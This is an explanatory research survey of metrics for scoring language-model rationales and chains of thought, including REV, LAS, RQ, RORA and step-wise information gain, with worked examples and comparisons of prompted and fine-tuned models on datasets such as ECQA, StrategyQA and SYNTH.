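By this measure, rationales from the best of four fine-tuned T5-Base designs scored roughly as well as human explanations. That design, which wrote a separate rationale for every possible answer before choosing one, scored 6.7 on e-SNLI and 10.3 on CoS-E, compared with 4.3 and 14.7 for human explanations. The margins of error were 2 to 5 points.

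To check the evaluator, three of the researchers did its task themselves on 600 items. Their judgments of leakage correlated with the model's at 0.53, but the LAS scores of individual items correlated at only 0.29. Crowdworkers' quality ratings hardly followed LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the rationale leaked the answer.

### Why both metrics reward vacuous rationales

In the earlier bathing example, an evaluator that sees only the question might choose "dry skin". If it also reads the vacuous rationale, it can copy "slip and fall" from it, and the item scores +1, the same as with the human explanation about slippery bathrooms. If the evaluator already answers correctly from the question alone, both rationales score 0. An accuracy difference on a single item can only be −1, 0 or 1, so it cannot show that only the human explanation gives a reason.

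The grouping in LAS stops a large leaking group from dominating the average, but a rationale in that group still gets full credit for giving the evaluator the answer. If every rationale leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by scoring several kinds of rationale for the same ECQA questions. Scores run from −1 to 1.

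| Rationale | RQ | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| Human explanation | 0.425 | 0.365 |
| Human explanation plus "The answer is …" | 0.432 | 0.373 |
| Vacuous rationale | 0.402 | 0.425 |
| "The answer is …" alone | 0.432 | 0.506 |

RQ hardly separates the four, and LAS puts the two empty rationales above the human explanations.

### Deriving REV

Chen and colleagues changed the evaluator's baseline from the question alone to a vacuous rationale b, which combines the question and the answer. They then score a rationale r only on what it adds to b.

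In information theory, this quantity is the conditional mutual information between the answer Y and the rationale R, given B:

I(Y; R | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | R, B)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about the answer. Calculating it exactly would require the true probabilities of all possible texts, which nobody knows. The theory of V-information, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020 and Hewitt and colleagues extended to conditional cases in 2021, replaces them with the best predictions that a chosen family of models V can make:

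H_V(Y | B) = the lowest average of −log f[b](y) that any model f in V can reach

H_V(Y | R, B) = the lowest average of −log f[r, b](y) that any model f in V can reach

Here f[b](y) is the probability that f gives to answer y after reading b. The difference between the two entropies is the information in R that models in V can use. In practice, one trained model, g′, stands in for the best predictor from b alone, and another, g, for the best predictor from r and b together. The score for a single rationale is:

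REV = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y)

This equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A dataset's REV score is the average over its items.

To build b for a commonsense question, Chen and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter T5 that turns a question and an answer into a statement. It combined "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and "refrigerator" into "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For natural language inference, they filled in a template, such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]". A second model then paraphrased the result so that the evaluators could not simply learn the template's wording.

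Both evaluators are T5-Large models that the team fine-tuned on the dataset's correct answers. In training, g′ received only the vacuous rationale, while g also received the human explanation. The trained pair can score any rationale for any answer, including a model's wrong answer.

### A worked example and the ceiling

Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.40 when its input is the sentence about mushrooms. The table shows the scores that three invented rationales would get, calculated with natural logarithms.

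| Rationale | Probability from g | REV |
|---|---|---|
| Cold slows the growth of mold. | 0.88 | log(0.88 / 0.40) = 0.79 |
| Mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator. | 0.40 | log(0.40 / 0.40) = 0 |
| Mushrooms grow in damp forests. | 0.10 | log(0.10 / 0.40) = −1.39 |

A positive score means the rationale supports the answer and adds something to b. Zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it supports a different answer.

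No probability exceeds 1, so log g[r, b](y) is at most 0 and REV cannot exceed −log g′[b](y). In the example, this ceiling is −log 0.40 = 0.92. If g′ had given the answer a probability of 0.95, even a perfect explanation could score at most 0.05.

Scores have no corresponding lower limit. One T5 model answered "desk" when asked where there is likely to be more than one desk drawer, but its rationale supported "office". That rationale scored −4.75, enough to cancel out six rationales that each score 0.79.

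Because of the ceiling, REV scores from different datasets are not comparable. Chen and colleagues scored human explanations and the rationales of fine-tuned T5-Large models on four datasets, including QuaRTz, which has two-option questions about how one quantity affects another.

| Dataset | Human | T5, given the correct answer | T5, answer first | T5, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
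| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Human explanations appear to carry 18 times as much information on QuaRTz as on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI scores to explanations that follow a template like "A implies B". But the vacuous rationale for e-SNLI also states whether the premise implies the hypothesis. This nearly gives away the label and leaves little information for any explanation to add.

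On QuaRTz, an average of 1.39 is possible only if g′ typically gave the correct answer a probability of 0.25 or less, whereas guessing between two known options would give it 0.5. The probability is likely this low because g′ is not given the options and has to identify which words in the vacuous sentence are the answer.

Comparing scores makes more sense within a dataset, because the vacuous rationales are similar enough. ECQA and CoS-E explain answers to the same test, so the gap between the scores of their human explanations probably reflects the known flaws of CoS-E. On CoS-E, explanations from the T5 model that received the correct answer even scored higher than the human explanations it was trained on.

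### How well REV agrees with people

Chen and colleagues tested REV against human judgment on 230 ECQA questions. Three crowdworkers read each answer with its rationale and decided whether the rationale justified the answer. If it did, they rated how much information it added, from 0 ("none") to 3 ("enough"). A rationale that most of them rejected scored −1.

People ranked the human explanations first. T5's rationales followed, ranked from best to worst as those it wrote when given the correct answer, when it answered before explaining, and when it explained before answering. REV gave the same order, while LAS and RQ reversed the last two. Evaluators built from T5-Base, BART and GPT-2 reproduced REV's ranking.

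This is fairly weak support, since it rests on the order of four averages, and the last two REV averages differ by only 0.024. REV's advantage is clearer on vacuous rationales, which it scored low and the other two metrics scored high. The crowdworkers did not rate those, because they had already learned in training to recognize them as empty.

In another test, the team took 250 correct answers and found sentences in a knowledge base that mentioned the answer without explaining it. These sentences scored 0.26 on average, while human explanations of the same answers scored 1.14. As an explanation of why a dog would communicate by barking, "Bark is covering" scored −4.37, while a human explanation that defined a bark as a dog's cry scored 2.11.

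Jiang and colleagues found much less agreement between REV and human ratings on StrategyQA, the yes/no dataset. Crowdworkers rated rationales that four prompted models wrote for 229 questions, using nearly the same scale. REV's correlation with the ratings of individual rationales was only 0.05. People rated GPT-4's rationales highest, at 2.69, and those of Flan-T5, a much smaller model, lowest, at 0.39, but Flan-T5 had the highest REV score.

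### What REV misses

REV does not check whether a rationale is true, and it can reward a rationale that supports a wrong answer. When asked where people normally take a bath, a T5 model answered "hotel room" and wrote that bathing "is normally done in hotel rooms". REV gave this rationale 0.32, the same score it gave a human explanation of why someone with a ticket would eat hot dogs at a baseball stadium. RQ gave the hotel rationale −1 because the rationale led the evaluator away from the correct answer. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting REV alongside accuracy.

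The scores also depend on the evaluator and the explanations it was trained on. Chen and colleagues' T5-Large evaluators gave ECQA's human explanations an average of 0.79, while Jiang and colleagues' smaller T5-Base evaluators gave them 0.28. An evaluator trained on poor explanations, such as those in CoS-E, may score a good one too low. Chen and colleagues also tried only one way of writing the vacuous rationale for each task.

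Some circular rationales score highly. The fine-tuned T5's rationale for the bathing question only restates the question and answer, yet it scored 1.28. Similarly, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 as a reason to park in a driveway, close to the human explanation's 0.48.

These scores make sense if g′ has to guess which words in the vacuous sentence are the answer. A rationale that repeats "slip and fall" or "driveway" helps g find them, even if it explains nothing. Restating the question should also help, because the words in b that are missing from the question must be the answer. Jiang and colleagues found that restating the question scored 0.436, higher than any other REV score they report.

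Their own metric, RORA, goes back to using the question as the baseline and tries to make the evaluator ignore leaks:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The words that influence it most are probably leaks, since so weak a model cannot follow an argument.
2. A T5 model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, which creates versions of the rationale whose leaks point in different directions.
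3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that changes between them.

The score is the log-probability that this evaluator assigns to the answer, minus the log-probability assigned by an evaluator that sees only the question. The next table compares this score with REV. The two scales differ, so only the order within each column matters.

| Rationale | REV, ECQA | RORA, ECQA | REV, StrategyQA | RORA, StrategyQA |
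|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanation | 0.284 | 1.30 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Human explanation plus the answer | 0.271 | 1.33 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Vacuous rationale | 0.013 | 0.325 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Answer alone | −0.010 | 0.025 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

REV works as intended on ECQA. On StrategyQA, it gives the highest score to the bare answer and the lowest to the human explanation, while RORA puts both kinds of human explanation well ahead. RORA also correlated more strongly with people's ratings of individual rationales, though the correlation is still modest (0.36). RORA does not check facts either, and its results depend on how strong the penalty is. A very strong penalty makes the evaluator ignore useful content too, so every score falls toward zero.

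### FRAME's tests of the metrics

In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) proposed three requirements for metrics based on simulatability. They used the model's answer alone as a reference rationale, since nothing can be more consistent with the answer than the answer itself.

- The reference rationale should score higher than any other.
- Its score should stay the same when a rewording keeps its meaning, and change when the meaning changes.
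- Its score should not depend on how often the explained model is right.

The team tested a metric like RQ, a metric like LAS but without the leakage groups, and a new metric. The new metric resembles the LAS-like one, but its evaluators start from random weights instead of a pretrained language model. The table shows two of the tests, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Test | Dataset | RQ type | LAS type | No pretraining |
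|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the bare answer (higher is better) | e-SNLI | −1.7 | 9.1 | 54.8 |
| | CoS-E | 21.2 | 22.2 | 23.5 |
| Difference in that score between items the model got right and wrong (lower is better) | e-SNLI | 20.2 | 33.0 | 1.9 |
| | CoS-E | 22.6 | 25.5 | 6.3 |

A pretrained evaluator can often predict the answer without any rationale, which leaves little room for a rationale to improve the prediction. This ceiling effect also limits REV. An evaluator without pretraining depends more on the rationale. The RQ type still did best on the second requirement for CoS-E, because its score changed the most when the researchers changed the rationale's meaning.

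Chan and colleagues repeated the first test with five people and 50 questions. To keep the participants from using their knowledge of English, they shifted every letter one place forward in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp", and let them learn the patterns from a few examples. The bare answer's score rose from 51.6 to 71.6.

FRAME's first requirement treats the bare answer as the ideal rationale, which conflicts with REV's purpose. A metric that meets this requirement measures how well a rationale matches an answer, not whether it adds a reason. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their reference rationale conveys very little about anyone's reasoning, and conclude that research should move beyond this kind of consistency.

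### Measuring each step of a chain

A chain of thought can contain some useful steps and some useless ones, which a single score would hide. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, applied REV's formula to one step at a time, with the earlier steps in place of the vacuous rationale. For step sᵢ and the chain's final answer â:

information gain = −log g′[s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁](â) + log g[s₁, …, sᵢ](â)

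ReCEval scores correctness separately. It splits each step into claims and uses a natural language inference model to estimate whether the step's conclusion follows from its premises and whether it contradicts anything earlier. On each measure, a chain gets the score of its worst step. In one chain about what keeps the Moon in orbit, the first step concludes that "the moon and earth are planets", which is false and does not help answer the question.

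The researchers added errors to human-written reasoning chains and measured how well the scores detected them, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for none. Information gain reached 0.67 for irrelevant sentences and 0.68 for paraphrases of earlier steps, compared with 0.54 and 0.64 for the best earlier method. For exact repetition, the earlier method scored higher, at 0.83 compared with 0.66.

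About 73% of the intact human chains had a positive gain at every step, compared with 35% to 39% of the chains with a planted useless step. Because more than a quarter of the intact chains contain a step without a positive gain, one low score is weak evidence of a bad step. Keeping the chain that ReCEval ranked highest out of 20 sampled for each school mathematics problem also raised a Flan-T5 model's accuracy from 17.3% to 20.5%.

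ReCEval measures progress toward the answer the model gave, so steps toward a wrong answer can count as informative. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2024) measures progress toward the correct answer instead. Its method fine-tunes a separate model to predict that answer from the reasoning so far. If that model's prediction stops improving at some step, the reasoning has probably gone wrong there. The method needs the correct final answers but no human labels for the individual steps. In tests on arithmetic and two sets of mathematics problems, it found faulty steps more reliably than methods that judge a step by whether the final answer is right.

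### Metrics in 2025 and 2026

Some newer metrics don't require training an evaluator. *Think or Not?* (2025) takes the probabilities of the possible answers from the reasoning model itself and measures how much each step reduces uncertainty about the answer. A step that makes the model confident in a wrong answer also counts as a gain, so the paper adds a second measure that tracks only the correct answer.

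*Chart-RVR* (2025), a study of questions about charts, uses an existing 72-billion-parameter model as the evaluator. The score is the evaluator's log-probability of the correct answer with the rationale minus its log-probability without the rationale. On questions that the models answered correctly, prompted chains of thought lowered the probability the evaluator gave to the correct answer, while rationales from fine-tuned models generally raised it. The measure has no vacuous baseline, so a rationale can raise its score by stating the answer.

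Length is another possible confound. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) compared seven datasets and found a correlation of 0.895 between the average length of their rationales and the rationales' V-information. Harder tasks may need longer and more informative explanations, but anyone comparing a long chain of thought with a one-sentence rationale should still check whether length explains the difference.

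Researchers also still use simulatability, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which averages its results over five evaluators. But modern evaluators contain so much knowledge that the old problems have returned and are now worse. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gave language models examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and asked them to predict its decisions on new texts.

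The researchers chose the test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. An evaluator that always gave the correct label would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time. Evaluators given only the class names matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, so they must have shared many of its mistakes. Adding explanations, including free-text rationales, changed their predictions little. The clearest gains came on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the evaluators did worse without help.

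Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" forces an evaluator to learn from the examples, but explanations can then leak the answer again. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only named the hidden class, such as "surgeon", and it scored higher than every real method of the same type. They recommend including one like it in any such comparison to show how much of a score comes from revealing the class name.

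## Do prompted rationales carry more new information than fine-tuned ones?

Large prompted models have received higher REV scores than a small fine-tuned model, but there is little evidence that prompting is the reason. The scores come from different questions, and the prompted models were far larger. Two studies from 2025 compared the methods on the same base model and got opposite results. Rationales from both kinds of model can also score high while supporting a wrong answer.

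### The REV scores side by side

REV measures how much more a rationale helps an evaluator predict an answer than a sentence that merely joins the question and answer. Chen and colleagues used it to score rationales from a T5-Large model they had fine-tuned on ECQA. In a separate experiment, they scored chains of thought for CommonsenseQA, the test whose answers ECQA explains. These chains came from text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3, and LaMDA, Google's 137-billion-parameter dialogue model.

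| Source of the rationales | Order | Average REV |
|---|---|---|
| Human explanations, ECQA test set | Correct answer known | 0.79 |
| Human explanations, another 250 ECQA items | Correct answer known | 1.14 |
| Fine-tuned T5-Large | Correct answer supplied | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned T5-Large | Answer first | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned T5-Large | Explanation first | 0.56 |
| Prompted GPT-3 | Explanation first | 0.92 |
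| Prompted LaMDA | Explanation first | 0.99 |

The chains of thought score 0.36 and 0.43 higher than T5's explanation-first rationales, and they also score higher than the human explanations on the test set. Chen and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it is weaker evidence than it appears.

The choice of questions can change the average score by about as much. Human explanations scored 0.35 higher on the other 250 items than on the test set. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because a random sample would be that far off only if individual scores had a standard deviation of nearly 3, and the human explanations printed as examples all score between 0.28 and 2.11. The selection may have mattered, since the team paired these 250 answers with sentences from a knowledge base. There is no human score for the questions that GPT-3 and LaMDA answered, so those questions may also tend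 to produce high scores.

A few very low scores can also pull the average down sharply, because REV has no lower limit. If 90% of T5's rationales scored 0.92, which is GPT-3's average, and the other 10% scored −2.7, T5's average would be only 0.56. The explanation-first T5 is especially prone to low scores because it did not write its answer freely. After it wrote a rationale, the researchers selected the most probable answer choice. This can raise accuracy, but it weakens the link between rationale and answer. In one case, T5 wrote that people "call it run when they are going for run", but the selected answer was "falling down", and the rationale scored −1.06. Part of T5's deficit may therefore come from mismatched answers rather than a lack of information.

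The wording of the chains may also raise their REV scores. In the CommonsenseQA prompt by Wei and colleagues, a typical rationale first describes what the answer must be, such as something that absorbs ink, and then names the only choice that fits, a blotter. This largely restates the question, which can raise the score without adding a reason. However, T5 was trained on the same human explanations as the ECQA evaluators. If Chen and colleagues also used those evaluators for the chains, T5's rationales should have had an advantage because their style was familiar to the evaluators.

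### How much depends on the model

The largest difference is size. LaMDA is almost 180 times as big as T5-Large, which has about 770 million parameters. Jiang and colleagues show how much the choice of model can matter when the prompting stays the same. They gave four models the same two worked examples and had each explain the correct answers to StrategyQA's yes/no questions. People rated the new information in each rationale from −1 to 3.

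| Prompted model | Human rating | RORA | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 0.283 | −0.066 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 0.253 | −0.083 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.16 | 0.100 | −0.035 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.39 | 0.061 | −0.013 |

Flan-T5 Large, a version of T5-Large with extra training on instructions, is the same size as Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned model. People found almost nothing new in Flan-T5 Large's prompted rationales. One question was whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers, in Los Angeles, to the White Sox, in Chicago. Llama 2's rationale for the answer "yes" was that the wall is long and that both are baseball teams, with no mention of distances.

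These results suggest that a model must be quite capable before a short prompt can draw useful information from it. They do not show how well a fine-tuned model would have done on StrategyQA. Unlike REV, RORA agrees with the human ranking, and it scores the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 rationales above the human explanations, which scored 0.115. These explanations give relevant facts without the reasoning that connects them, so they are fairly easy to outscore.

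### What people found in GPT-3's rationales

The 250 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for Wiegreffe and colleagues would be a fairer comparison for T5's score of 0.78, because both models received the correct answer. Chen and colleagues scored these rationales but published only the distribution of scores, without an average. They mainly used the rationales to compare the metrics with human judgment.

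The human raters judged whether each rationale supported the correct answer. When Chen and colleagues counted any REV score above zero as support, REV matched the raters' judgments 80% of the time. LAS was positive for only 35% of the rationales and RQ for 23%. Most of the rest scored exactly zero (56% with LAS and 60% with RQ), which can happen when the evaluator can already predict the answer without the rationale.

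Raters gave these rationales an average of 0.5 for support on a scale from −1 to 1, or about three "yes" answers in four. A metric that labeled every rationale supportive might therefore have come close to the 80% agreement with people. Agreement on support is also a weak test of REV's main purpose, since a rationale can support an answer without adding anything to it.

When people rated whether rationales added new information, GPT-3's averaged 0.1 and ECQA's human explanations 0.6, or roughly 55% and 80% "yes" answers. By REV, however, GPT-3's chains of thought scored higher than the human explanations on the test set. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the GPT-3 versions, prompts and questions all differed. But the raters judged new information directly, so their ratings are better evidence, and they suggest that GPT-3's early rationales added less than human ones. The raters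 did not assess a fine-tuned model, so it remains unclear whether GPT-3's rationales added more than T5's.

### Informative rationales for wrong answers

GPT-3 answered 77% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's chains of thought had a slightly higher average REV score. Within each model, the scores were distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. Most were positive in both groups, and the averages were close, especially for GPT-3.

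This is expected because a good argument for the model's answer scores well on REV whether or not the answer is correct. Chen and colleagues concluded that the chains supported the models' predictions but could not guarantee that those predictions were correct. They thought this partly explained why chain-of-thought prompting had barely improved accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

The fine-tuned T5 produced high-scoring rationales for wrong answers too in a test with noisy inputs. Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ² to the vectors representing the input tokens while the model answered ECQA questions. They raised σ² in steps up to 30, which made the answers and rationales progressively worse, and scored the outputs with all three metrics.

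| Metric | T5 explains first | T5 answers first |
|---|---|---|
| REV | Falls as noise increases | Holds up to about σ² = 20, then falls |
| RQ | Falls in a similar way | Responds less to noise, and wrong answers increasingly dominate the average |
| LAS | Responds less to noise | Responds less to noise |

LAS probably responded less because its evaluator trains on the explained model's outputs, so it can learn to predict garbled answers from garbled rationales. RQ uses the correct answer as its target, so it behaves differently from REV once T5 starts making mistakes. When T5 answered first, REV stayed high despite those mistakes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to T5 generating reasonable-sounding rationales for its wrong answers.

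One of their examples asks what is likely to happen to someone who does housework all day. The correct choice is "get tired".

| σ² | T5's answer | What the rationale states | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Get tired | Housework all day is likely if you are getting tired | 1.36 |
| 15 | Backache | Backache is a condition of being tired, and housework all day makes you tired | 1.29 |
| 20 | Boredom | People get bored easily when they are bored | 0.72 |
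| 25 | Backache | Backache is being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line | 1.33 |
| 30 | Incoherent text | Incoherent text | 0 |

These rationales are hardly informative by ordinary standards. The first restates the question, the second supports "get tired" better than "backache", and the third is circular. The definition of backache at σ² = 25 adds something, but it is wrong. In another example, about not paying attention while bathing, T5's rationale at σ² = 15 scored 1.20 for "slip and fall" even though it never mentions slipping or falling. It only defines bathing as washing the body and not paying attention as not paying enough attention to it.

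The test clearly shows that REV can stay high while a fine-tuned model's answers get worse. It is weaker evidence that the rationales contained new information, because REV also gives credit to some rationales that only repeat the question or the answer.

Other measures do find a difference between explanations of right and wrong answers. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compares the words that language models cite in their explanations with the words that simple, transparent classifiers use as evidence. Explanations of correct predictions cited more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones than explanations of wrong predictions. This method measures the use of evidence already in the input, whereas REV is meant to measure what a rationale adds, so both results can be true.

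### Comparisons that start from the same model

Two studies from 2025 control for model size by comparing a prompted model with further-trained versions of the same model. Neither uses REV, and both train on rationales from other models instead of people.

*Chart-RVR*, the study of chart questions, compares three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model: the original prompted to reason, a copy fine-tuned on 6,000 examples with rationales, and another copy trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each model's rationales changed the evaluator's log-probability of the correct answer.

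| Model | ChartQA | ChartQA, human-annotated part | PlotQA | EvoChart | ChartQAPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | −5.04 | −3.46 | −2.25 | −9.13 | −0.04 |
| Fine-tuned | −2.22 | +0.09 | +1.13 | −6.82 | +1.75 |
| Reinforcement learning | −4.30 | +0.30 | +3.66 | +0.02 | +2.41 |

The fine-tuned model's rationales scored higher than the prompted ones on all five sets and had a positive effect on three. But the main evaluator, Qwen2.5VL-72B, had generated the rationales used for fine-tuning, so it may score text in its own style higher. The team used a second evaluator as a check. The scores also count only correctly answered questions, so the models' rationales did not cover exactly the same questions.

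*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) reports the opposite for 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Its measure, information gain, uses perplexity, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into steps, and an evaluator calculates the perplexity of the correct answer after each one. For a chain of t steps:

information gain = (1/t) · Σᵢ (perplexity before step i − perplexity after step i)

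In medicine, the study separately measures the share of steps whose facts agree with textbooks.

| | Starting model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain per step, medicine | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Information gain per step, mathematics | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Steps with correct facts, medicine (%) | 49.7 | 63.4 | 60.2 |
| Accuracy, mathematics (%) | 40.5 | 51.9 | 61.7 |

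Fine-tuning cut the information gain per step by more than a third on average, even though it made the medical facts more reliable and the mathematical answers more accurate.

Length may explain part of the drop. The study found that fine-tuned models added redundant steps, and averaging over steps lowers the score for these longer chains even if the whole chain is just as informative. For instance, a total gain of 3.9 comes to 0.39 per step over 10 steps but 0.22 over 18. *Chart-RVR* scores the whole rationale at once, so it doesn't have this penalty.

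The choice of evaluator may also have contributed. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* used a separate evaluator to avoid the bias that models show toward their own output, but that evaluator, Qwen2.5-7B without further training, was also the starting model for its medical experiments. So in each study, the more informative rationales came from the side more closely related to the evaluator. A fairer test would use an evaluator unrelated to either side and score whole chains on the same questions.

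### How information builds up along a chain

Newer models often write long reasoning before they answer, and much of it adds no measurable information about the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied three open models on mathematics, logic and graduate-level science questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its answer and confidence.

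Confidence usually jumped in a single step. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest gain from one sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On average, this jump came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset, and after only 13% to 23% in Google's Gemma 4. After the jump, the answer was essentially settled, even when the model later questioned or rechecked it.

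Scalena and colleagues left out chains that had not helped, such as those where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Across all chains, the informative share could be even smaller. But a step that leaves the answer unchanged may still be useful, for example if it checks for mistakes and finds none.

Changes in uncertainty may also help separate right answers from wrong ones, which REV failed to do for GPT-3 and LaMDA. In *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, Guo (2025) had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B solve competition mathematics problems, then measured the entropy of a third model's predictions for the answer after each step. Entropy fell steadily along chains that ended in a correct answer. Along chains that ended in a wrong answer, it often stayed flat or rose in the harder subjects, while in the easier subjects it fell but remained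 higher than along correct chains.

Difficulty could explain some of this pattern, because the correct and incorrect chains come from different problems. The probability of the correct answer, which is closer to what RQ and *Chart-RVR* measure, did not consistently separate the two groups and was often higher for the incorrect chains. Guo also needed the correct answers to calculate the entropy, so the method would not work unchanged on questions with unknown answers.

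Falling uncertainty can't guarantee progress toward the truth in any case. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) proves this with a small example. A model gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each. Its first reasoning step is equally likely to raise the correct answer to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. Either way, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, so the step always looks informative. The average change in the log-probability of the correct answer is nevertheless negative:

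½ · log(0.9 / 0.5) + ½ · log(0.1 / 0.5) = −0.51

Reasoning can improve accuracy and still be invalid as an argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an experiment on synthetic school mathematics problems in which 30% of the sentences in the reasoning were out of order. On problems of one fixed difficulty, the model still answered 75% correctly, compared with 25% when it wrote no reasoning.

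## Are prompted rationales true to the text, and do they support the answer given?

In 2022, most of InstructGPT's rationales supported its answers, but many misstated the passage in the prompt. A later model, text-davinci-002, made far fewer of these mistakes. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that current models' reasoning in English rarely conflicts with their answers, although flawed steps are still common, especially when the answer is wrong. No study appears to have compared the factuality of prompted and fine-tuned rationales on equal terms.

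### Do explanations raise accuracy?

The main evidence comes from Ye and Durrett, who tested GPT-3, InstructGPT, text-davinci-002 and OPT, a model from Meta that is as large as GPT-3. They used 250 test questions from each of three datasets:

- SYNTH consists of artificial puzzles about who does what to whom. The prompt contained 16 solved examples.
- AdvHotpot asks questions that require facts from two paragraphs, which appear alongside two misleading ones. Half of the questions are ones that a prompted GPT-3 model had answered wrongly. The prompt contained six examples, with explanations that the researchers wrote themselves.
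- e-SNLI is the inference dataset described earlier. The prompt contained 32 examples.

Each table cell gives accuracy without a rationale, with a rationale before the answer, and with a rationale after it. The figures are averages over five sets of prompt examples for InstructGPT and three for the other models.

| Model | SYNTH | AdvHotpot | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 / 29.6 / 40.2 | 49.7 / 52.6 / 43.3 | 44.0 / 39.3 / 43.4 |
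| GPT-3 | 49.5 / 47.1 / 51.3 | 49.1 / 54.1 / 48.7 | 43.3 / 40.4 / 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 / 58.5 / 53.6 | 53.2 / 58.2 / 51.5 | 56.8 / 41.8 / 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 / 86.9 / 81.1 | 77.7 / 82.4 / 77.2 | 69.1 / 75.6 / 69.4 |

For the three weaker models, rationales helped in some cases and hurt in others. Only text-davinci-002 gained accuracy on every dataset when it wrote the rationale before the answer, and the gain is clear only on SYNTH. On e-SNLI, accuracy rose by 6.5 points, but its standard deviation across sets of examples was 7.6. Ye and Durrett could not explain why text-davinci-002 benefited more, because OpenAI had not published how the model differed from InstructGPT.

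Other researchers had reported larger gains from explanations, mostly on tasks such as arithmetic that resemble running a program. Ye and Durrett suggest that reasoning about a given text differs from such tasks. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the examples did not help GPT-3 or InstructGPT either.

### Judging a rationale on SYNTH

A SYNTH puzzle has eight short sentences that combine two verbs and two professions in every possible way, so a model can't find the answer from the verb or the profession alone. One puzzle contains these facts:

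| Person | Action | Other person | Other person's profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew | calls | Richard | governor |
| Megan | supervises | Adam | governor |
| Tiffany | calls | Nicholas | musician |
| Robert | supervises | Elizabeth | musician |

The question is who calls a governor, and the correct answer is Matthew. The model answered "Tiffany, because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas."

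Ye and Durrett judged SYNTH rationales automatically with two rules:

- A rationale is factual if both of its statements appear in the text exactly. "Tiffany calls Nicholas" does, but "Nicholas is a governor" does not, so this rationale is nonfactual.
- A rationale is consistent if its two statements link the person in the answer to the verb and profession in the question. This one links Tiffany to calling a governor, so it is consistent.

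Only one person in each puzzle fits the question, so a rationale that passes both tests always comes with the correct answer.

For AdvHotpot, the researchers judged the rationales by hand and agreed closely on factuality (kappa of 0.85 on 100 shared items). For e-SNLI, they judged only consistency, because the explanations often depend on general knowledge that the text neither confirms nor contradicts.

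### Consistent but false

The next table shows the percentage of rationales that passed each test. The accuracies differ slightly from those above because each row uses a single set of prompt examples.

| Model and dataset | Written first | Accuracy | Factual | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, SYNTH | Rationale | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| | Answer | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| InstructGPT, AdvHotpot | Rationale | 62.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 |
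| | Answer | 54.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 |
| InstructGPT, e-SNLI | Answer | 62.0 | Not judged | 98.8 |
| OPT, SYNTH | Rationale | 30.0 | 77.2 | 47.2 |
| | Answer | 39.6 | 64.0 | 81.2 |
| GPT-3, SYNTH | Rationale | 46.8 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| | Answer | 52.4 | 52.4 | 83.2 |
| text-davinci-002, SYNTH | Rationale | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 |
| | Answer | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 |

When InstructGPT gave its answer before its rationale on SYNTH, 95.2% of the rationales were consistent, meaning they supported the answer, but only 51.6% were factual, meaning they were true to the text's eight short sentences. Checking only for consistency would therefore miss most of the factual errors. Ye and Durrett warn that such fluent explanations could persuade users to accept wrong answers.

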